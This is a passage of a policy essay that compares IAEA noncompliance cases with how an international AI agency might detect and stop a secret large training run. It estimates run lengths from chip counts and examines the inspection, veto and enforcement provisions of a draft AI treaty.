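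Other proposals would change how noncompliance is found. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to treat any special report on a single state as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General explicitly said otherwise. He thought the Secretariat would not soften its reports in response, because it could not risk having covered up what later proved to be a secret programme. Findlay objects that the process has benefited from flexibility and should not be made automatic. He adds that a Director General could say otherwise each time, in which case nothing would change. Findlay's argument is stronger, because the Secretariat stopped using the word "noncompliance" when it acquired consequences, and would have the same reason to use the exemption.

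Findlay also describes attempts to write guidelines. In 2004 Australia suggested reserving the term for breaches that might affect international peace and security. Carlson later drew up questions for judging a case, such as whether the undeclared work could produce material for a bomb, whether the breaches formed a pattern, and whether the state was obstructing inspectors. Jenkins, the former British governor, found that the cases the Board thought it had to report to the Council shared several features, including concealment and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons.

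Findlay considers Carlson's questions sound but doubts they would settle a dispute, because an accused state could contest words such as "significant", "pattern" and "inadequate" one by one. Jenkins himself warned that a precise definition could give a majority an excuse to ignore a dangerous case that fell outside it. He preferred to let precedents accumulate, as courts do.

A definition of non-compliance would have done little to change the speed of the five cases. By November 2003 the Board knew that Iran had secretly enriched uranium and concealed it for years, which would meet almost any definition. The governors who held back wanted to protect a negotiation. In Syria, doubtful governors might have found it easier to agree on Carlson's question about obstruction than on the purpose of a demolished building. A definition would have made more difference to South Korea and Egypt, because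 the Board would have found it harder to avoid the word "non-compliance".

### How much flexibility the record supports

Findlay concludes that no case has followed the path laid down in the Statute and that nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic", because the evidence is usually ambiguous at first and new questions often appear just as inspectors are settling the old ones. He adds that cases can be connected, as those of Libya, Iran and North Korea were through Khan's network. He would rather rely on accurate reports, a politically skilled Director General and well-informed governors. He also says flexibility leaves room for diplomatic solutions that no drafter could have foreseen.

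He overstates the point about the Statute. Once Blix had reported Iraq and North Korea as noncompliant, the Board found each in breach and reported it to the Council within two days, much as Article XII.C requires. The long period before Blix's report was the irregular part, and the Statute barely covers it. But he is right about automatic penalties. They would affect the stage after the finding, and fear of them has tended to delay the finding itself.

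The longest delays came when nobody had to answer a particular question by a particular date. In February 1993 the Board gave Blix a month to report back on North Korea, and it made its finding 35 days later. In September 2003 it gave Iran until the end of October, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment ten days before the deadline. After five years of inconclusive reports on Iran's undeclared sites, the Board asked Grossi in November 2024 for a comprehensive assessment, and it voted on a finding 203 days later. Deadlines usually led to a vote or a concession, though not always to a finding.

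Goldschmidt's 30-day ultimatum for Syria therefore has more support in the record than his standing resolution does. The Board could go further and commit to voting within two regular meetings of any report that describes a breach, with governors still free to vote no. It would then have voted on Iran by March 2004, although a majority might well have rejected a finding while Iran was keeping its promise to suspend enrichment. The rule would have sped up the Syrian case only if the deadline had run from Syria's refusal of a second visit, because the Secretariat took two and a half years to state a conclusion.

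## How little time a secret AI training run would leave

Even if a rule required the IAEA's Board to vote within two regular meetings, up to six months could pass between a report and the vote. Developers have trained some of the largest AI models in about three months. To stop a secret training run before it finished, an AI agency would have to act faster than the IAEA usually has. How much faster depends mainly on how many chips the developer has and how efficiently it uses them.

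### What sets the length of a run

The AI models behind chatbots consist of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. The work is arithmetic, which developers measure by counting the individual operations. They call the total the training compute and spread it over thousands of specialised chips, so the length of a run is a division:

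run length = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest when they wait for data or break down.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, has published estimates of compute and training time for more than a hundred models. Six of them used more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and each took 89 to 104 days to train. The largest, xAI's Grok 3, used about 32 times as much compute as the smallest, Mistral Large, but finished training two weeks sooner. Developers have mostly made runs bigger by using more and faster chips, not by training for longer.

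In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the length of the longest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The six largest runs do not fit that trend well, since their training times hardly changed across models released between March 2023 and February 2025. In the same analysis, Epoch AI puts a ceiling on useful run length, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early.

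If progress multiplies what a day of training achieves by g each year, then among runs that end on the same date, a run of T years achieves an amount proportional to T ÷ gᵀ, which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a given sum buys 1.35 times as much computing power. That makes g about 4 and the best length about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A developer who feared discovery would probably train for much less time, because each extra day adds to the risk of being caught.

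### A run of 145 days

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

The first two inputs are close to those of a real model. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and researchers use it as a unit for comparing data centres. Newer models have probably used more operations, since Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year.

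Utilisation is harder to check. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 older chips with a combined top speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations over 95 days, which implies 34 per cent utilisation. For Grok 4, it estimates 246 million hours of H100 time, or about 102 days on 100,000 chips, which implies 56 per cent. Epoch AI warns that the Grok 4 figures rest largely on xAI's often vague public statements. Using these two percentages in the example gives a range of 102 to 170 days, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption.

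The number of chips matters much more. The run would take 21 days on the 700,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle. On 10,000 chips it would take almost four years, which is too long for anyone to attempt.

When the run in the example would become illegal depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set a limit on training compute that nobody may exceed, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The run would pass the lowest limit in about seven hours and the next in about three days. It would never reach the highest, but both proposals with that limit would require a licence above 10²⁵. No agency could act within seven hours, so the practical deadline is the end of the run, when the model is as capable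 as its developer intended.

### How better algorithms shorten it

Improved algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with a range of two to six. At six times the efficiency, the example run would take about 24 days instead of 145. The table gives the run time at each rate on the same 100,000 chips. A developer could instead use the gain to train on fewer chips, so the last column gives the number that would finish in 145 days.

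| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run length after one year | Run length after two years | Chips for a 145-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 145 days | 100,000 |
| Twofold | 72 days | 36 days | 25,000 |
| Threefold | 48 days | 16 days | 11,000 |
| Sixfold | 24 days | 4 days | 2,800 |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of three for the first year and a factor of nine for the second. An agreement with rules based on any one of these rates could be badly wrong within two years.

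The last column may matter more than the shorter runs. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. At the central rate, two years of progress would bring the example close to that size.

A secret project might fall behind the rest of the field, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments. But it would not have to discover everything itself. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about a proposed deal between the United States and China, the author writes that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

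The IAEA's Board has reached a finding in under 145 days only on Iraq (20 days), Romania (about seven weeks) and Libya (82 days). The Security Council had already ordered the inspections in Iraq, and the other two states had reported themselves. The Board's 1993 finding on North Korea would have come 166 days after a 145-day run ended. With a 48-day deadline, the Libyan finding would also have come too late, and with a 24-day deadline, only the finding on Iraq would have been in time. All these times are measured to a vote, not to the point when anyone was made to stop. The 30-day snapback procedure did end in a penalty, but it would also miss a 24-day deadline.

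### Starting the clock at construction

These comparisons assume that the agency learns of the run on the day it starts. The agency would have longer if it spotted the data centre during construction. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large American sites on Epoch AI's map take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes about two years.

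Those projects are much bigger than the example requires. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, whereas the sites on the map are designed for around 1,000 megawatts. A smaller site could be built much faster. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days, after being told to expect two years. It saved time by converting an old home-appliance factory, according to Gardizy in *How Elon Musk’s Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals*. By the time passengers in a propeller plane circled the building to photograph it, it already housed one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips.

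The next table assumes a 145-day run that starts as soon as the site is working. The 150 days for the finished roof is the time Epoch AI usually allows for fitting out a building.

| First sign the agency notices | Days until the run ends |
|---|---|
| Construction starts, at the slowest pace on Epoch AI's map | About 1,460 |
| Construction starts, at the pace of Stargate Abilene | About 875 |
| Builders finish the roof | 295 |
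| Construction starts, at the pace of Colossus 1 | 267 |
| The run starts | 145 |

At the Abilene pace, the Board would have had time to make its finding on North Korea, which took 311 days, and the Security Council would have had time to pass its first resolution 40 days later. At the Colossus pace, the finding would have come 44 days too late. The first finding on Iran and the finding on Syria would both have missed the Abilene deadline.

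The clock could start even earlier, when a government orders the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time developers need to obtain it. But the earlier start helps inspectors only if the government buys and builds after inspections begin. A government that expected an agreement could set chips aside beforehand and put them in a finished building.

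A reader's comment quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that China, if it started a year before a deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute this way without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If all of them matched the H100, China could hide roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips, and the example run would take 716 days with the fewest chips and 51 with the most. The world will have more chips by the time of any deal. The same reader puts the group's middle estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in under ten days, though the author replied that this figure leaves out the chance of detection. The group says it is still substantially uncertain about its model of covert projects.

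### Whether anyone would notice the site

Large data centres are hard to hide because they must release their heat outdoors, and satellites can see the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, a little smaller than the one in the example. Its figures come partly from satellite images, so outsiders can already study a site of this size in China. The example run would take about 179 days there.

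But Huawei was not trying to hide Horinger. Epoch AI uses satellite images mainly to examine data centres it has already found through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. A government hiding a site would suppress those clues. Coverage is incomplete even for sites that nobody is hiding. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of over 500 machines that captures an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

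Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that outsiders cannot trace about a million chips to an owner, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the group's proposal.

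These figures describe how many chips could go missing, or how large a site must be for satellites to recognise it. They don't give the probability that an agency would notice a hidden site before the site started work. An agency might find a site only after its training run had finished, just as the IAEA learned of Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

### Why a finished model is harder to contain than a reactor

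A state that finishes a reactor, as Syria nearly did, still has to run it for some time and reprocess the fuel before it has plutonium for a weapon. Inspectors can watch the buildings where this happens, and an air force can bomb them.

A finished model is a file that can be small enough to fit on a portable drive. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even if the agency closed the data centre the day after the run ended, it could not be sure nobody had copied the model. Stopping the run halfway might not entirely remove the danger either, because developers routinely save the weights during training in case of a breakdown, and the last saved version may already be very capable.

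Others could also steal the weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report concluding that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies could keep weights from a determined state. A secret project would presumably guard its model more closely, but a theft would give the model to a second government that the agency might not suspect.

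The comparison with a reactor is imperfect because copied weights do nothing without chips to run them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, but the number of chips still limits how much work the model can do. An agency that took control of the training site would therefore reduce the threat even if copies survived.

### Time after the run

A government may still need time after training before it can use the model, but an agency should not count on more than a few extra weeks. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. Developers spend some of that time on testing and preparing a product, and a secret project could skip much of this. It could also start using the model privately at once, for example to design its successor.

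A country that trains a powerful model first might not keep its advantage for long, however. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones by exploiting gaps in export controls and training their models on the output of American models. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in promoting this account.

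That reasoning is weaker under an agreement, because the other countries would be keeping to the limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a secret run uses 5 × 10²⁶, 50 times as many. Developers who obeyed the limit could match it only when algorithms had become 50 times as efficient. That would take about three and a half years at Epoch AI's central rate, and a little over two at the highest rate. If the agreement also restricted research on algorithms, a secret developer would find it harder to shorten its run but would stay ahead for longer afterwards.

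## Whether an international AI agency could find and report a breach faster

An AI agency could probably move faster than the IAEA at a declared data centre, where inspectors could monitor the chips and compare a training run with a numerical limit. At a hidden site it would face many of the same delays as the IAEA. It would also face a new obstacle, because the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, can each veto a Security Council resolution.

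No such agency exists. By 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres had expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty. The draft borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

### What the proposals cover

Most researchers in this field have worked on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets enforcement aside and assumes governments strongly support the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups detection methods into six layers, each meant to check compliance from start to finish on its own. One method is to inspect chips to confirm that nobody has sent them to an undeclared data centre. If a state defeated one layer, an agency using three would still have two.

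*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future work how an agency would make its main decisions and handle violations. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues study five security arrangements and end by asking what an AI agency could do on its own authority and how far it would depend on the Security Council or individual states.

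The focus on detection makes sense because most of the delay in the nuclear cases came before the Director General's report. But better sensors would not stop an AI agency's staff from worrying, as the IAEA's did, about how governments would react.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is optimistic about detection after comparing treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. The IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

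Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, governments could make AI verification no harder than the nuclear verification they have already managed. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that could expand quickly. The conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. A record of "no known major failure" also leaves out any violations that nobody discovered.

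Baker adds that the weapons programmes the older IAEA system missed all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. This was partly because the programmes were slow, as Libya's was, whereas a government could finish a secret training run in months.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed rules for deciding how to respond to a breach come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an example for governments to negotiate over, and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does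 not yet exist.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and roughly two years to reach the upper one. States would have 120 days to find and declare their larger clusters. They would then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

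The agency would have a technical staff, led by a director-general, and an Executive Council. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues model the Council on the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members and decides by majority.

A suspected breach would go through these steps:

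1. A state tells the accused state, the director-general and the Council about its concern. The accused state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the concerned state can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Every Council member must agree to it.
3. The accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. During that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
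4. If the Council decides that there was a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

Anyone with credible information could start this process, and a state could ask for an inspection without waiting for the five days to end. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues halved that, and suggest even five days may be too long.

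### Where the draft would save time

Numerical limits would settle some of the questions that held up the IAEA's Board. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster above the 16-chip limit is a breach regardless of how its owner uses it. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model there. In Syria, by contrast, the Secretariat took three years to say what a demolished building had probably been.

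Under the draft, governments would also assume that unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A similar nuclear rule would have let them assume in 2003 that Iran's undeclared enrichment was aimed at weapons, without evidence of a link to a weapons programme.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises an objection to the comparison with nuclear inspections. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance, and methods for examining the inside of a model are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

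That is a good reason not to require an agency to judge how dangerous a model is before it can act. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them much as they count fuel rods.

Countries would still argue about the limit, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. The draft lets the director-general lower a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so the United States and China could dispute what counts as a breach while a case was open.

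Inspectors at declared sites would not have to wait for a tip. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above the lower limit in writing before it started, and the staff could order a pause if monitoring found worrying behaviour. Permanent inspection has a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Each country kept inspectors at certain sites in the other around the clock, and they checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item.

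Under the draft, the staff would also have to give the United States and China everything it learned, immediately and unfiltered, so both governments could reach their own conclusions. The IAEA Secretariat, by contrast, can hold back evidence while it talks to the accused state.

### Where it would be as slow as the IAEA

The breach procedure sets deadlines only for the accused state, with none for the Council to approve an inspection or decide whether there was a breach. The IAEA's cases stalled longest where there was no such deadline. Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act alone, but the Council could miss that timetable without breaking any rule.

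The inventory could also reveal a breach too late. If a state moved chips to a hidden site the day after updating its list, it could finish a 48-day run before the next update was due. Inspectors would have to notice the missing chips themselves. The requirement to report transfers would help against careless owners, but a cheating government would ignore it.

A hidden site would be much harder to detect. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a network of 300 sensor stations that can pick up the sound waves and airborne particles from an explosion, which analysts use to work out where it happened. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal. The building gives off heat that satellites can detect, but analysts can learn little from it about what the chips inside are doing.

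An AI agency would therefore depend on governments' intelligence services, as the IAEA does. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the agency its own intelligence service because that would be unprecedented. The draft requires a state that discovers an illegal training run to report it. Such a rule might have pressed the United States to tell the IAEA about Syria's reactor before Israel bombed it. But an intelligence service that wants to protect a source can delay reporting by saying that it is not yet sure.

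People inside a secret project could also reveal a breach. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. The treaty it violated had no inspections, and the programme came to light only after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989, 16 years after it began. The draft offers informants asylum and protection from retaliation, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not.

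That might bring people forward sooner, but a secret AI project would have far fewer potential informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and think a few hundred of them are critical. An informant would also have only weeks or months to speak up.

If inspectors reached a hidden site, the accused government could say it was only running existing models. Scher and colleagues say checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an old one is doing nothing dangerous. The government could also claim it had done many small training runs instead of one big one. Neither claim would matter if the site held more chips than the rule against undeclared clusters allowed.

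Military secrecy would also make breaches harder to find. The draft would allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive data centres, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. That would make the agreement easier to accept, but states might hide a run there. North Korea and Syria refused inspectors access to places they called military.

### Treaties that already have deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for a fast inspection. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every member the right to demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. Members may stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or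 clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state making the request nor the accused state can vote.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable for a challenge inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site, and the two sides can negotiate the exact boundary for up to 72 hours, so the state must let them in within 108 hours of landing. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office, and the final report is due 30 days after the inspection.

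An AI agency could not copy these rules unchanged. With 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours before entry, a government would have up to five days to stop a run and delete the records. The accused state may also log off its computers during the visit to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine those computers. Inspectors may not search people leaving the site, so somebody could carry the model out on a portable drive. The draft agreement on AI allows such searches, but they would not stop anyone from sending the model over a network.

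The chips would be much harder to remove, because a government would have trouble moving tens of thousands of them in five days while inspectors checked departing vehicles. Inspectors working on the chemical weapons timetable could therefore probably prove that an undeclared cluster existed, even if they could no longer prove what it had been doing.

Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, the Executive Council must approve an inspection before it can start. Article IV gives the Council 96 hours from the request to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, which could be as late as 29 days after the request.

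Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a state that has accepted the list of inspectors in advance must issue visas within 48 hours of an application.

| Arrangement | What it takes to inspect a suspected site | When inspectors get in | Deadline for deciding on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One member's request, unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | Within 108 hours of landing | None |
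| Test-ban treaty | Votes of 30 of 51 Council members | They must arrive in the country within six days of the request | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Agreement of every Council member, at first the United States and China | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision | None |

Nobody has tested either treaty's inspection deadlines in a real case. No state is known to have used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls such a request "uncharted territory" in its subtitle. The test-ban treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it, including the United States and China, the two countries that an AI agreement would need most.

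The best evidence that inspectors can move quickly is that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send a team to investigate an alleged chemical attack in under 24 hours. The International Peace Institute (2017) credits this to the OPCW having staff and money already in place. An AI agency could copy that arrangement, but a government could still refuse to let its inspectors in.

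### Best and worst cases

We can use the treaty deadlines to estimate how fast an AI agency might work if everyone met them. The estimates below start on the first day of a secret run and assume that the agency has evidence of it that day. They exclude travel time and allow one day for a vote, which is how long the IAEA's Board took on North Korea once it had Blix's report.

The estimate for the institute's draft allows the full five days for an explanation and one day for access, and assumes that the Council approves the inspection at once. The draft sets no time limits for the inspection or the report, so the estimate uses the chemical weapons figures of 84 hours for the inspection and 72 hours for the report. The total is 12.5 days, plus the vote. The chemical weapons estimates allow the full ten days for an explanation and the maximum time for each later step.

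| Course of events | Days to a decision | 145-day run | 24-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's deadlines | 13.5 | 131.5 days left | 10.5 days left |
| Chemical weapons deadlines, with a vote on the preliminary report | 22.5 | 122.5 days left | 1.5 days left |
| Chemical weapons deadlines, with a vote on the final report | 49.5 | 95.5 days left | 25.5 days late |
| The IAEA's pace on North Korea | 311 | 166 days late | 287 days late |
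| A Council member blocks the inspection | No decision | Run finishes | Run finishes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a review of the final report, so 49.5 days is the fairer figure for its rules as written. A vote on the preliminary report would save 27 days, but governments would judge the accusation before the accused state had checked the draft for confidential information.

The best case requires early evidence as well as quick inspectors. If a tip arrived on day 100 of a 145-day training run, the draft's timetable would fit in the remaining 45 days, but the full chemical weapons timetable would not. In the worst case, which the evidence on hidden sites does not rule out, the tip would come after the model was finished, too late for any inspection to prevent the breach.

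A run at a declared site could end much sooner than any of these estimates, because inspectors would already be there and the staff could order a pause. A government planning to cheat would therefore probably use an undeclared site.

Even a Security Council decision on day 14 would not stop the chips from running. Sanctions take time to have an effect, and the Council's sanctions on North Korea did not make it give up its nuclear weapons. An AI agency would need a way to make a state end a breach within days.

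### Why the Security Council may not help

Wasil and colleagues warn that relying on the Security Council for enforcement can end in deadlock. The OPCW suspended Syria's membership rights in April 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Council and the case remained largely unresolved.

In the most important AI cases, the accused state would have its own veto in the Security Council, whereas the accused states in the nuclear cases needed a permanent member to use one for them. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force under Chapter VII, so China or the United States could veto sanctions against itself. The IAEA's record offers little guidance here because its Board has never found a permanent member in noncompliance.

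A case involving the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suggests what might happen with an AI agency. The United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but the OPCW did not open an official inspection because it judged the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia.

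The other case is New START, the 2011 successor to START I. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and the US State Department declared it noncompliant about five months later, in January 2023, without needing any other government to agree. Inspections did not resume after the finding. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and that June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

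A referral could still be useful against other countries. If a smaller state started a secret training run, the United States and China might both want to stop it and so not use their vetoes. Russia and China similarly voted for sanctions in the first Iranian case. A smaller state with a powerful protector, as Syria had, would be much safer from Security Council action.

The draft agreement mentions the Security Council as one place to appeal but does not rely on it, and it allows a veto in its own Council at an earlier stage. A challenge inspection in China would need China's consent, since the rule makes no exception for the member being inspected. In 1993 North Korea could refuse a special inspection, but it could not stop the Board from requesting one or voting on the refusal. Under the draft, China could block the request.

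Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for this choice, because neither the United States nor China is likely to join an agreement whose other members could outvote it. They also expect each country to run its own verification using the agency's data. The United States might well conclude that China had cheated even if the Council did not, but it would lose the inspection that could confirm or disprove its suspicion.

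Wasil and colleagues point to another drawback of consensus. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms exports, Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the control lists. The other members cannot expel it without everyone's agreement, and the arrangement has no formal procedure for expulsion.

### Ways around a veto

An AI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. If the Council had only two members, and the accuser and the accused could not vote, nobody could block an inspection, so each country would have a right to inspect the other. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something close to this in START I, which allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities.

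The main objection is that governments would use inspections to spy on or harass a rival. The draft already limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year and requires inspectors to protect secrets. With those limits, a country that expects its rival to cheat seems likely to gain more from being able to demand inspections than from being able to block them. The chemical weapons rule shows that governments will sign such a provision, but its long disuse suggests that they may hesitate to use it. Snapback, the reversed vote that restored sanctions on Iran, worked legally, but Russia and China would not help enforce the sanctions.

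An agency could order a suspected training run to stop while inspectors investigated, and let it resume if they found nothing wrong. This would suit AI better than it suits many other industries, because developers can resume a run from the last saved copy of the model. A halt of 12.5 days, the time the draft's procedure would take before a vote, would lengthen a 145-day run by about 9 per cent. A false alarm would therefore do little harm compared with letting a dangerous run finish.

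An order for a provisional halt would have to take effect without a vote, and only a broad majority should be able to lift it. Under the draft, staff can order a pause in a monitored run, but either Council member, China or the United States, can veto that decision and restart its own run. A government that denies having a hidden site will also not obey an order to switch it off. Provisional halts would therefore be most useful against private companies and at declared data centres.

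**Penalties agreed in advance.** Goldschmidt's proposed standing resolution would make a state suspend sensitive nuclear work after an IAEA finding. For AI, governments could build the penalty into the chips. Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that would need regular approval from several countries for new chips to keep working. They propose the locks to discourage states from leaving the agreement, but the locks would also work as a penalty for a breach. The other countries could stop the chips by withholding approval, and a Security Council veto could not prevent this.

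They also suggest giving the United States and China switches to shut down each other's clusters, and placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either would act faster than sanctions. But a government would be letting a rival turn off computers on which its economy might depend, and the rival could do so in an unrelated dispute. Locks that require several countries' approval carry less of that risk, because one hostile government could not use them alone.

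Existing chips have no such locks, so a hidden stock of them would keep running. Scher and colleagues also warn that chip owners could probably get around today's monitoring technology. The penalty would become more useful as new chips replaced old ones, if engineers could make the locks hard to remove.

To get around a blocked Council, the draft lets any member take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The member should try steps such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action. The Council reviews the case, but the member does not have to wait for its approval.

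This is the fastest route in the draft and the most dangerous. Nobody outside the attacking government has to check its evidence beforehand, and such evidence can be badly wrong, as American intelligence about Iraqi weapons was in 2003. The later review would be a weak safeguard against the United States or China, because the Council needs consensus to find that either had acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action without permission, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, and that written conditions may prevent some abuse.

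The threat might deter a small state, but a strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a promise not to retaliate would be hard to trust. A government that doubted its evidence or feared the response would have reason to wait for an inspection, and the accused power could block that inspection under the draft.
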